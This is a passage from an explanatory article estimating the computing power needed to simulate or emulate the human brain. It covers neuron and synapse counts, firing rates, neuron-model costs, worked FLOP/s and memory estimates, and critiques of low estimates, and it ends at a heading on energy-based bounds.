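# How much computing power it takes to simulate the human brain, and how parallel hardware and learned models change the answer

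## What it means to simulate a brain, and how the cost is measured

A brain simulation is a computer program that calculates, moment by moment, the activity of a network of model neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes a machine that Marvin Minsky and Dean Edmonds built in 1951 from vacuum tubes and motorized dials. It had a small array of neuron-like units that could learn. About seventy years later, a group led by Lu ran a network of 86 billion model neurons, the number most textbooks give for the human brain, on about 14,000 graphics processors.

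Computing power is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of FLOPs a machine does per second, where a FLOP is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom listed the computing requirements for different kinds of brain model. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) reports that these range from 10^15 FLOP/s for a coarse model of neural populations to 10^43 FLOP/s for a model of the random motion of single molecules. Most of this 10^28-fold difference comes from the choice of what to reproduce.

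### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that specializes in signaling. Its branches, the dendrites, collect signals from other cells, and a long fiber, the axon, carries signals away. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions different inside and outside, so there is a voltage across the membrane. If incoming signals push this voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage jumps and falls back within about a millisecond. This pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon to the synapses, the connections with other neurons. There it may release a chemical that crosses a tiny gap and slightly raises or lowers the next cell's voltage. Modelers usually represent the size of this effect with a single number, the synaptic weight. The weights change with the past activity of both neurons, and most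 neuroscientists think that learning depends on such changes.

Most estimates of the brain's computing power rely on this standard account, which is incomplete. Carlsmith lists several omissions: chemicals that spread through tissue and alter whole groups of neurons at once (neuromodulators), direct electrical junctions between cells, the electric fields of neighboring neurons, and glia, which are non-neuronal cells about as numerous as neurons that may do more than maintenance. It is an open question whether simulating any of these would require much more computing power.

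### How many, how connected, how busy

The figure of 86 billion neurons dates from 2009, when a Brazilian group dissolved the brains of four men aged 50 to 71 into a suspension of cell nuclei, stained the neurons' nuclei and counted them in samples. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that four brains are too few to estimate a population average precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from 73 to 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count he could find, made with the same technique on five elderly women, gives an interval of 61 to 73 billion. The women's brains were lighter, but weight and neuron number showed no clear relation within that group, so weight may not account for the difference.

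Roberto Lent, whose laboratory produced the lower count, still defends the usual number. In *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025), he stresses the difficulty of post-mortem work on human brains and recommends caution in using any such estimate. A different technique, counting cells under the microscope in sampled slices, also gives the number some support. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* applied this technique to four Danish brains and found the 2009 results to be in the normal range. But that comparison left out the cerebellum, the folded structure at the back of the brain, which holds about 69 of the 86 billion neurons. The disagreement matters little for estimates of computing power, because 61 and 99 billion differ only by a factor of 1.6, far less than the uncertainty in the other two counts.

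Synapses are harder to count because they are less than a thousandth of a millimeter across, are visible only under an electron microscope, and begin to decay soon after death. Most estimates give the average neuron 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, for a total of 10^14 to 10^15. The best figure is 164 trillion for the neocortex, the brain's outer sheet, based on five young men's brains, with a spread of 17% between individuals. Since the neocortex alone has more than 10^14 synapses, the bottom of the range is a round number and very unlikely to be the true total.

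The firing rate, the average number of spikes per neuron per second, is the least certain of the three. One way to estimate it is to record from neurons and count their spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues give 0.5 to 4 spikes per second as typical of human recordings at rest, most of them from patients. But electrodes pick up neurons that fire and easily miss those that rarely do. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* cites evidence that around 90% of neurons rarely fire, in which case recordings may overstate the average about tenfold.

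The other way to estimate the firing rate starts from the brain's energy supply. Spikes use energy because pumps have to push the ions back afterwards, so dividing the available energy by the energy used per spike gives a maximum number of spikes. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) explains how Peter Lennie did this in 2003. He started from how fast the cortex burns glucose, converted that into molecules of ATP (which supply cells with energy), and worked out how many were available for spiking. This gave an average of 0.16 spikes per second. Even when all his assumptions favored a low energy use per spike, he got only 0.94, and he calculated that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. AI Impacts extended the cortical figure to the whole brain and got about 0.29, but had little confidence in the method and settled on a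 range of 0.1 to 2.

Carlsmith gives most weight to the energy argument and uses 0.1 to 1 spike per second, a reasonable working range that may be low. The review *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports that real spikes use much less energy than the standard energy budgets assumed, because the sodium that enters during a spike is only about 25% above the theoretical minimum. If each spike uses less energy, the same energy supply allows more spikes. The review also suggests that the budgets may have underestimated the energy needed to recycle chemicals at the synapse, which would lower the estimated rate. A later energy budget based on rodents, in *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*, allows about 4 spikes per second. A true average of several spikes per second would therefore not be surprising, but the 100 per second used in some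 older estimates of brain power is almost certainly too high.

### Three goals that share a name

Somebody who asks what it takes to "simulate a brain" may have any of three things in mind.

Simulating a brain can mean simply running a model the size of a brain. Lu's network, for example, had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. No one knows how a human brain is wired at the level of single synapses, so the group generated the connections from probabilities estimated from brain scans. A run like this shows how large a model the machine can handle, but the model need not think, remember or resemble any particular person's brain.

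A much harder goal is to reproduce a particular brain. Zanichelli and colleagues use Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction between simulation and emulation. A model is a *simulation* if it gives the same outputs as its target for the same inputs and starting conditions, however it produces them. It is an *emulation* if it produces those outputs through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots, trained on a person's diary. It may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would find the actual trace of the memory, or report that there was none.

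The phrase "at a chosen level" covers a wide range of models. A model that implemented every connection in a brain but used very crude neurons would still be an emulation of a sort, though a bad one. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, which has to be measured by comparing the model's predictions with the living brain. They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the neurons. Neuroscientists commonly use "simulation" more loosely, for any run of a neuron model on a computer, even one that doesn't match any particular brain's outputs. According to an article published in May 2026 by the Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, a human emulation in the strict sense is probably a few decades away, partly because of a lack of data.

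The remaining goal, task matching, is to do what a brain can do by any means. Carlsmith's question is about this goal, and one of his example tasks is reading a description of a complex software problem and producing working code within an hour. A system that matches tasks doesn't need to preserve anyone's memories or contain anything like a neuron. It doesn't even have to be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, since any good solution will do, not just the one a given programmer would have written.

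The brain is still evidence of how much computing power is enough for task matching, though not of the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares this to wondering whether you have enough bricks to bridge a river when the only bridge you know of is an old one. If you count the bricks in the old bridge, you know how many are enough but not how few would do, because nobody designed it to use as few as possible. Similarly, if a brain model performed every human task on 10^15 FLOP/s, that much would be enough, but a quite different program might need far less. And if emulating your brain turned out to need 10^25 FLOP/s, it would not follow that writing software as well as you do needs anything like that.

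### The ladder of detail

For the first two goals, the computing power needed depends on how closely each model neuron follows a real one. The simplest model in wide use, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, tracks only a voltage, which behaves like the water level in a leaky bucket. Inputs raise the voltage, it drains away by itself, and when it reaches a threshold the neuron spikes and the voltage resets. A model like this, with no spatial shape, is called a point neuron. Other point neurons reproduce more of a real neuron's behavior. Eugene Izhikevich's model adds a second quantity that tracks recovery after a spike, which lets it produce bursts and other rhythms seen in real cells. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, based on experiments on the squid's giant axon, follow the opening and closing of sodium and potassium channels, so they reproduce the spike's shape as well as its timing.

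A neuron's shape also matters, because a signal that arrives far out on a dendrite affects the cell differently from one that arrives next to the cell body. Compartmental models account for this by dividing the cell into connected pieces, each with its own voltage and ion channels. Some use thousands of pieces, though two to five may be enough for many purposes. Unlike a point neuron, such a model can produce local spikes in its dendrites. Synapse models also vary in detail. The simplest treat a synapse's effect as a fixed jump in voltage, while others give the jump a realistic rise and decay or make the synapse weaken with heavy use. To learn and form new memories, a model needs synapses that change over the long term, however detailed its neurons are.

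At the lowest level, that of molecules, programs can simulate the individual atoms of an ion channel. These simulations typically cover a few billionths of a second, or a few millionths on the best hardware, while many of the channel's important movements take milliseconds or longer. Zanichelli and colleagues think it unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way for any useful length of time, but they expect such simulations to supply numbers for coarser models.

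Nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and got the impression that their default assumptions play a central role in how they approach the question. Some started with simple models that have had some success and wanted strong reasons for adding anything, while others started with the cell's full complexity and wanted each simplification justified. Because the evidence is thin, neither group can easily prove the other wrong, so the choice of starting point can strongly affect an estimate of FLOP/s.

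### Operations, memory, data movement and delay

Besides FLOP/s, a simulation needs memory to hold the current state of every neuron and synapse. It also has to move data between memory and processors, and from one processor to another, which hardware can do only at a limited rate. Delay matters too, because most simulations advance in time steps of 0.1 to 1 millisecond of brain time, and even a very short message between two processors takes some time to arrive. These are all requirements for running a finished model. Making the model is separate and can take vastly more computation. For example, one image classifier that Carlsmith mentions needs about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture and took about 10^19 to train.

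Memory can limit a simulation even when the processor is fast enough. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a simplified mouse brain takes roughly 10^14 FLOP/s, which a single top graphics processor of 2025 could supply. But the simulation also needs one to two terabytes of memory, and the processor has 0.288 terabytes. A simulation can sometimes use more computation to save memory, or more memory to save computation. Izhikevich didn't have the roughly 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights of a very large brain model, so his program recomputed the anatomy at every time step.

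The usual measure of a simulation's speed is the slowdown factor, the number of seconds a computer takes to simulate one second of brain activity. A factor of 1 means the simulation runs in real time. Lu's network ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often its neurons fired.

A machine with plenty of FLOP/s can still be too slow, as an invented example shows. Suppose the time step is 0.1 milliseconds, so that real time means 10,000 steps a second, and the arithmetic for each step takes 0.05 milliseconds. The arithmetic alone would run at twice real time. But the processors must also fetch the state of the synapses from memory, which takes 0.15 milliseconds, and exchange lists of the neurons that have spiked, which takes 0.12. If none of this overlaps, a step lasts 0.32 milliseconds and the slowdown factor is 3.2. Infinitely fast arithmetic would only reduce it to 2.7.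 Twice as many processors, each with its own memory, would halve the time for both arithmetic and fetching, which reduces the factor to 2.2. Adding more processors would help less and less, and if the exchange still takes 0.12 milliseconds, the factor can't fall below 1.2.

Real machines have been moving toward this situation. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak FLOP/s have grown about threefold every two years, while the rates at which chips can read memory and exchange data have grown only 1.6-fold and 1.4-fold. A simulation that needs all three therefore speeds up by less than the increase in peak FLOP/s with each new generation of hardware.

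No one has a working emulation of a human brain whose computing needs we could measure, so the evidence is indirect. Some researchers multiply counts of neurons, synapses and operations. Others derive limits from the brain's energy supply, or estimates from the traffic between its cells. An old argument is that neurons are too slow, and people respond too quickly, for the brain to work like a sequential program. Engineers have timed large models on supercomputers and on chips they designed for spiking neurons. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to imitate single neurons and whole circuits, sometimes with a fraction of the original computing power. AI systems that do human tasks without simulating anything give direct evidence about the computing power needed to match people at those tasks. Several people also used such estimates to make dated forecasts, long enough ago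 that we can now check them.

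## Estimates from counting neurons, synapses and operations

The most common way to estimate the computing power a brain model needs is to count the brain's parts, decide how many operations each part takes per second, and multiply. Carlsmith lists nine such estimates from 1989 to 2017, ranging from about 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second. In 1989, Ralph Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 spikes per second and got 10^16. In 1998, Nick Bostrom used half as many synapses but assumed 100 spikes per second and five bits per spike, and got 10^17. In 2017, Max Tegmark assumed one spike per second and got 10^15. With Tegmark's firing rate, Bostrom's estimate would also have been about 10^15. Most of the spread comes from inputs like these rather than from differences in method. Agreement between the estimates is therefore weak evidence that they are correct, because a mistake in the shared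 method would affect all of them.

### The formula

A spiking model does two kinds of arithmetic. It works out the effect of each spike on the neuron that receives it, and it keeps every neuron's voltage up to date so that it knows when the neuron fires. Together these cost

FLOP/s = (S × r × c) + (N × f × k)

In the synapse term, S is the number of synapses, r is the average firing rate in spikes per second, and c is the number of FLOPs it takes to process one spike arriving at one synapse. In the neuron term, N is the number of neurons, f is the number of time steps per second of brain time, and k is the number of FLOPs per neuron per step.

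The product S × r is the number of spikes arriving at synapses each second, since each synapse receives a spike whenever the neuron feeding it fires. Strictly, this holds only if neurons with many outgoing connections fire about as often as those with few. If the neurons with more connections fire more often, the true number is higher.

Either the neuron term or the synapse term can be larger, depending on the neuron model. There are at least a thousand times more synapses than neurons, but a program may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second, while a synapse may receive only one spike in that time, so the two factors of a thousand roughly cancel. At least one expert, however, told Carlsmith that the neuron term would be negligible.

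### Two neuron models and what they cost

The leaky integrate-and-fire model has one equation and one rule:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R × I

If V reaches V_th, the neuron spikes and V returns to V_reset.

V is the voltage across the cell's membrane and t is time. V_rest is the voltage the cell settles at without input. I is the input current, and R is the membrane's resistance, which determines how far a given current moves the voltage. The time constant τ, often 10 to 20 milliseconds, determines how quickly the voltage leaks back towards rest. V_th is the threshold and V_reset is the voltage just after a spike.

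*Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (Izhikevich, 2004) counts the operations in this model and ten others. With the constants combined into two numbers, a and b, and a time step of one millisecond, the new voltage is V + I + a − b × V. Calculating it takes three additions or subtractions and one multiplication, so the model needs 4 FLOPs per millisecond, plus a comparison with the threshold.

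Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model follows the currents through the membrane:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

dm/dt = α_m(V) × (1 − m) − β_m(V) × m

Two more equations, of the same form as the one for m, give h and n. C is the membrane's capacitance, the charge needed to change the voltage by one unit. The three subtracted terms are the sodium current (Na), the potassium current (K) and a leak current (L) that stands for everything else. The constants g_Na, g_K and g_L are the currents' maximum conductances, which measure how easily ions pass when every channel is open. E_Na, E_K and E_L are the voltages at which each current stops and reverses.

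The quantities m, h and n are the fractions of each type of channel gate that are open. A sodium channel conducts only when its three m gates and one h gate are all open, so if the gates move independently, the fraction of sodium channels that conduct is m³h. A potassium channel has four n gates, so its fraction is n⁴. In the gate equation, α_m is the rate at which closed m gates open and β_m is the rate at which open ones close. Both rates depend on the voltage, which is what produces the spike. When the voltage rises, the m gates open quickly and let sodium in, which raises the voltage further. The h gates then shut and the n gates open more slowly, which brings the voltage back down.

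Because this model simulates the shape of each spike, it needs short time steps. Izhikevich gives 120 FLOPs for a step of 0.1 milliseconds, or 1,200 per millisecond, which is 300 times as many as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron needs. The standard formulas for the six opening and closing rates contain one exponential each, and he counts an exponential as ten operations, so the exponentials account for half of the 120 FLOPs.

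Izhikevich listed 20 behaviors of real neurons, such as firing in bursts, slowing down under a steady input, and spiking after a delay that depends on the input's strength. The leaky integrate-and-fire model needs little computation but shows only three of them, and he advised against using it except to prove mathematical results. His own model can produce all 20 with suitable settings and takes 13 FLOPs per simulated millisecond by his count. It seemed to offer the behavior of the Hodgkin–Huxley model with about a ninetieth of the computation.

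Skocik and Long (2014) dispute that Izhikevich's model takes far less computation than Hodgkin–Huxley. Izhikevich had used time steps of 1 millisecond for his own model and 0.1 milliseconds for Hodgkin–Huxley. In *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, Skocik and Long instead worked out how short the steps had to be for each model's solution to be accurate, using three numerical methods. The leaky integrate-and-fire model still needed the fewest computations, but Izhikevich's model and Hodgkin–Huxley needed about the same number. For example, with steps of 0.01 milliseconds, Izhikevich's model would take 1,300 FLOPs per millisecond, slightly more than his figure for Hodgkin–Huxley.

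Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2020), in *On the accuracy and computational cost of spiking neuron implementation*, reversed the ranking. They found that the Hodgkin–Huxley model was accurate and needed little computation, while Izhikevich's needed the most. They concluded that FLOP counts are useful in theory but a poor guide to how much computation a model needs in practice. They tested only one firing pattern, regular spiking, so their ranking may not hold for neurons that burst. Even so, the ninetyfold gap between the two models is too uncertain to rely on heavily. The step size can also change how much computation the least demanding model, integrate-and-fire, needs. Carlsmith cites work from 1998 in which large networks of integrate-and-fire neurons needed steps of about 0.001 milliseconds to synchronize correctly, although other modelers get useful behavior from such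 neurons with steps of one millisecond.

### A worked example

In event-driven updating, the program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. With 10^14 synapses, an average of one spike per second arriving at each, and 10 FLOPs per spike, the synapses require 10^14 × 1 × 10, or 10^15 FLOP/s. In clock-driven updating, the program updates every synapse at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived. With one-millisecond steps and 10 FLOPs per update, the synapses require 10^14 × 1,000 × 10, or 10^18 FLOP/s.

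The neuron term for 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, at 4,000 FLOP/s each, is about 3.4 × 10^14. For Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, at 1.2 million FLOP/s each, it is about 1.0 × 10^17. The totals are:

| How the program updates synapses | Synapse term (FLOP/s) | Total with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons | Total with Hodgkin–Huxley neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a spike arrives | 10^15 | 1.3 × 10^15 | 1.0 × 10^17 |
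| Every millisecond | 10^18 | 1.0 × 10^18 | 1.1 × 10^18 |

The choice of neuron model changes the total almost eightyfold with event-driven synapses, but only by a tenth with clock-driven ones. A simulation that updates every synapse at every step can therefore use detailed neurons with little extra computation, while saving computing power requires reducing the operations for both neurons and synapses.

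The thousandfold difference between the two synapse terms is the number of steps per second divided by the firing rate. The difference would be ten thousandfold at 0.1 spikes per second and 250-fold at 4 spikes per second, the upper end of what recordings from people at rest suggest.

Event-driven updating doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Suppose a spike opens channels at a synapse and their effect then fades exponentially. Because this decay is predictable, the program can store the time of the last update and, when the next spike arrives, work out the remaining effect in one calculation. This doesn't work if the synapse also responds to something that changes continuously, such as the receiving neuron's voltage. A model that includes voltage-sensitive receptors may therefore have to calculate their effect at every step.

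Many simulations combine the two methods. In 2009 work that Carlsmith describes, an IBM group led by Rajagopal Ananthanarayanan updated neurons at every time step but synapses only when a spike arrived. The formula above has the same structure. But other experts routinely count updates at every synapse in every time step, and this alone explains much of the gap between low and high estimates.

#### Memory and overheads

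Simulating a synapse takes memory even when the synapse is silent. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, published by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, allows 8 bytes per connection in a spiking network, 4 to record which neurons it joins and 4 for its current state. At that rate, 10^14 synapses need 800 terabytes. Holding them would take about 2,800 of the 0.288-terabyte graphics processors mentioned earlier, but only about 13 could do the arithmetic for the version in the table that needs the least computation. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise judge that memory and the links between processors now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than processing speed does.

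Moving the data is harder still. If the program reads 8 bytes for each arriving spike, 10^14 arrivals per second require it to read 800 terabytes per second. Clock-driven updating would raise this to 800,000 terabytes per second. These figures don't depend on how many FLOPs a synapse takes, so better arithmetic units can't reduce them.

The formula also omits everything a computer does besides useful arithmetic. The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap describes a simulation with 22 million neurons of six compartments each and 11 billion synapses, the largest of its kind by 2006. The roadmap divides the machine's nominal capacity of 11.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s by the number of synapses to get 1,045 FLOP/s per synapse. But the simulation took 5,942 seconds for each second of brain activity. To run in real time at the same efficiency, it would have needed a nominal capacity of about 6 million FLOP/s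 per synapse.

Each synapse in the simulation had three state variables. If updating a variable takes 10 FLOPs, and the program did it 10,000 times a second, the count is 300,000 FLOP/s per synapse. That is a twentieth of the capacity the simulation used, so a machine sized by this count would have been far too small. The rest of the capacity presumably went to waiting for data, exchanging messages, and idle arithmetic units.

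Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a simplified mouse brain would take roughly 10^14 FLOP/s and one to two terabytes. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so this allows about 1.4 million FLOP/s per neuron. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with 10,000 event-driven synapses would need only about 100,000 FLOP/s at the rates in the worked example, so their estimate presumably allows for more frequent updates, more complex neurons or busier ones. If each human neuron needed the same resources, a human brain would take about 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s and 1,200 to 2,500 terabytes.

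### How Carlsmith arrived at 10^13 to 10^17

Carlsmith applied the counting method more carefully than most, aiming to estimate the computing power needed to match the brain's performance on tasks. He reasoned that a process inside a cell matters for task performance only if it eventually changes the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that reproduced all those signals could ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry. He therefore made separate estimates for the effect of spikes at synapses, for determining when each neuron fires, for learning, and for other kinds of signaling.

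He assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spike per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 spike arrivals per second. His low estimate is one FLOP per arrival. Because a spike either arrives or doesn't, the program can add the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage without multiplying anything. One study he cites found that a synapse's strength carries at least 4.7 bits of information, and he guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for the addition, instead of the usual 32-bit ones.

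Carlsmith's high budget is 100 FLOPs each time a spike arrives at a synapse. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar had allowed 40 for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and Carlsmith added a margin for things he might have missed. One possible omission is randomness, since a synapse often fails to release its chemical when a spike arrives. Carlsmith thinks drawing a random number would imitate this with little computation, though the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told him it was an open question whether the brain controls these failures in some more complex way. The low and high budgets give a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

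Estimates for firing decisions span the same range. The lowest, 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain, is for a unit like those in artificial neural networks, which performs one simple operation every 10 milliseconds. Izhikevich's model requires about 10^15 FLOP/s and Hodgkin–Huxley about 10^17. Carlsmith thinks Hodgkin–Huxley neurons are more than the brain's tasks require, partly because simpler models have predicted the spikes of real neurons fairly well. In one review he cites, such models predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. But the experimenters produced those spikes in a dish by injecting current directly into the cell body, which bypasses the dendrites and any processing they do.

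He again budgeted 1 to 100 FLOPs per arriving spike for learning, and he expected the other kinds of signaling to add little. Adding up the three budgets would give 3 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^17, but he thought the estimates were too imprecise for the factor of three to be meaningful.

Carlsmith explains in a note that he began with one FLOP per spike arrival, saw how much a margin of 10 to 100 times would cover, and then checked whether the other budgets fitted, so the three matching ranges are not separate lines of evidence. The width of the range comes from factors of 10 for the number of synapses, 10 for the firing rate, and 100 for the work per spike. None of these factors allows for synapses that are updated on a clock rather than when a spike arrives. He acknowledges that updating every synapse each millisecond would take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update.

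His overall view also draws on three other methods, based on artificial vision systems, the brain's energy supply and its internal communication. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and gives a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. These probabilities are his personal judgments, and he stresses that he is not a neuroscientist and that the experts he found may have leaned towards lower numbers. The figures are for matching the brain's performance on tasks, not for emulating it.

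### From 10^18 to 10^25

Sandberg and Bostrom listed what emulating a brain would require at successive levels of biological detail. They also counted items, which were connections at one level, then pieces of cells, chemicals and finally molecules. Dividing each total by the number of items counted gives the computing power per item.

| Level of detail | Things counted | Memory (terabytes) | FLOP/s | FLOP/s per thing counted |
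|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural populations | 10^13 connections | 50 | 10^15 | 100 |
| Spiking neural network | 10^15 connections | 8,000 | 10^18 | 1,000 |
| Electrophysiology (cells in compartments) | 10^16 state variables | 10,000 | 10^22 | 10^6 |
| Metabolome (small molecules in each compartment) | 10^18 concentrations | 10^6 | 10^25 | 10^7 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^20 states | 10^8 | 10^27 | 10^7 |
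| Random behavior of single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 | 10^18 |

The spiking network's 10^18, the most familiar number in the table, equals the clock-driven result of the worked example, but with ten times as many synapses and a tenth of the work per synapse. Carlsmith notes that it seems inconsistent with the rest of the table. Sandberg and Bostrom allow 10 FLOPs per connection and 1,000 steps per second, which with 10^15 connections gives 10^19, so the number could be ten times too low by their own method. It could also be a hundred times too high, because if the synapses were event-driven at one spike per second, 10^15 connections at 10 FLOPs each would need only 10^16.

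The increase from 10^18 to 10^22 operations per second comes mainly from doing more arithmetic per item. Dividing neurons into compartments raises the number of items only tenfold, but each needs a thousand times more arithmetic per second because the program solves equations for currents and channels at short time steps. Memory rises only from 8,000 to 10,000 terabytes. The number of items matters more in the next increase, to 10^25, because the program must now track a hundred chemicals in each of 10^16 compartments.

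The table estimates the computing power needed at each level of detail, but it gives no reason to prefer one level to another. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, the consensus was that the necessary level lay somewhere between the spiking network and the metabolome. The estimates for those two levels differ by a factor of ten million, and people who attend such a workshop are unlikely to be representative of neuroscientists.

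### Dendrites, plasticity, glia and neuromodulators

Critics object that low estimates leave out much of what neurons and neighboring cells do. Whether the brain's performance depends on an omitted process is a separate question from how much computation it would add, since an essential process can take little computation to simulate.

Dendrites are the most serious complication. In one set of recordings from live animals, they produced local spikes five to ten times as often as cell bodies did. Carlsmith's adviser Dario Amodei suggested that simulating them might still take little computation, because much of what they do seems to amount to adding up some of the neuron's inputs and applying a simple nonlinear function (one whose output isn't proportional to its input). Because dendrites branch like a tree, there can't be more of these functions than inputs.

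Carlsmith illustrates the argument with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. A point neuron adds them up and applies one function to the sum. At 1 FLOP per addition and 10 for the function, this takes 1,010 FLOPs. If the same inputs go to ten dendritic branches, each with its own function, and the cell body combines the results, the total is 1,120 FLOPs. Even with a branch for every input, the total would be only about eleven times that of the point neuron.

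But this comparison assumes that the neuron processes all 1,000 inputs at every step. At one spike per second, only about one input is active in any given millisecond, so the baseline is much smaller if synapses are event-driven. The branches may still need updating at every step, and each adds 11 FLOPs per step. For 86 billion neurons at 1,000 steps per second, ten branches per neuron add about 10^16 FLOP/s and a hundred add about 10^17. Dendrites could therefore account for most of the total if the estimate started at 10^15 FLOP/s, but they would add only 1 to 10% to one that started at 10^18.

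A 2003 model with a single layer of units representing dendritic branches explained 94% of the variation in the output of a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron, against 82% for a model without that layer. Because the comparison was with a simulation, it doesn't establish how well either model matches a living cell. Researchers have since trained much larger networks to imitate such simulations more precisely, and scaling one of them up to the whole brain gives about 10^21 FLOP/s.

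The usual reply to objections about plasticity, glia and neuromodulators is that slow processes need only rare updates. We can test this with the same arithmetic, multiplying the number of things to update by the updates per second and the FLOPs per update.

Simulating the growth and loss of connections would take relatively little computing power. In adult mice, 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps that carry many synapses, disappear and form over two weeks. If 5% of 10^14 human synapses changed that fast, there would be about 4 million changes per second. Even at a million FLOPs each, these changes would add only 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, less than half a percent of 10^15 FLOP/s.

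Simulating neuromodulators need not add much computation either, because they often take seconds or minutes to have their effect. Releasing a single packet of neuropeptides, one kind of neuromodulator, takes several hundred spikes. A program that adjusted every neuron's properties ten times a second, using 100 FLOPs per neuron each time, would add about 10^14 FLOP/s. Leaving neuromodulators out may ruin a model, because they can thoroughly change what a circuit does.

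Glia are about as numerous as neurons, and 20% to 40% of them are astrocytes, star-shaped cells whose fine branches wrap around synapses. Their fastest responses to nearby activity come within a few hundred milliseconds, and many of their signals take seconds. Updating each astrocyte ten times per second, at 1,000 FLOPs per update, would add at most 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Energy use also suggests that glia play a minor role, since a non-neuronal cell uses about 3% as much energy as a neuron by one estimate.

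The reply is weaker when the slow process happens separately at every synapse. Astrocytes can detect activity at single synapses, and the chemistry of learning takes place inside synapses. If each of 10^14 synapses had one slow variable that needed ten updates a second at 10 FLOPs each, the updates would require 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times the event-driven synapse term. A process that unfolds over a second is slow compared with a spike, but not compared with the time between spikes at an average synapse. It adds little computation only if it needs updates less often than spikes arrive, or changes predictably enough between spikes for the program to skip ahead.

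Many models of learning meet that condition. In Hebbian rules, a synapse strengthens or weakens according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, at about 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. If the rule depends on the exact timing of both neurons' spikes, the program has to act when either neuron fires, which roughly doubles the number of events. More elaborate models give each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories don't quickly erase old ones. These may take 2 to 30 times as much computation as a synapse with a single number. Konrad Kording, another neuroscientist Carlsmith consulted, suggested that the brain might also learn by adjusting its ion channels. These far outnumber synapses, so a fixed number of FLOPs per spike arrival might not cover them. Eve Marder, who studies small circuits in crustaceans, warned Carlsmith that separating slow and fast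 processes is risky because they interact.

These estimates omit electrical synapses, which join two cells directly and pass voltage changes quickly and continuously. A modeler may have to update them at every time step, whereas an event-driven simulation updates a chemical synapse only when a spike arrives. With one-millisecond steps and one spike per second, an electrical synapse would take as much computation as a thousand chemical ones. If one connection in a thousand were electrical, the total computation for synapses would double. Carlsmith expects electrical synapses to matter little, but mainly because neuroscientists treat them as minor.

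### Whether neurons and synapses are the right things to count

The count may also be far higher than the computing power needed to match the brain's performance on tasks. Neurons are unreliable, and the brain seems to use many of them to represent the same quantity. Carlsmith cites work from 2017 suggesting that about ten variables can describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons. If a program could compute with those variables directly, it might need much less than 10^13 FLOP/s. Carlsmith says he would study this possibility first.

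He also tried the counting method on a graphics processor, the V100, which has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Its real capacity is about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Nobody knows whether counting synapses leads to a similar overestimate, or whether synapses are closer to the level at which the brain does its useful work.

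A model that needs little computing power can also be wrong. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Not counting synapses, simulating every neuron with a Hodgkin–Huxley model would take less than 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s, which any phone can supply. But when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, no simulated worm behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations, and computing power was not the main obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models built on the worm's wiring now reproduce specific behaviors.

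## Bounds from energy use and estimates from communication

Counting a brain's operations requires first deciding what each neuron and synapse does. Two other methods avoid that decision. One calculates the most computing that the brain's power consumption, usually put at about 20 watts, could support. The other compares the number of signals that pass between neurons with the traffic computers can handle.

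### The least energy needed to erase a bit

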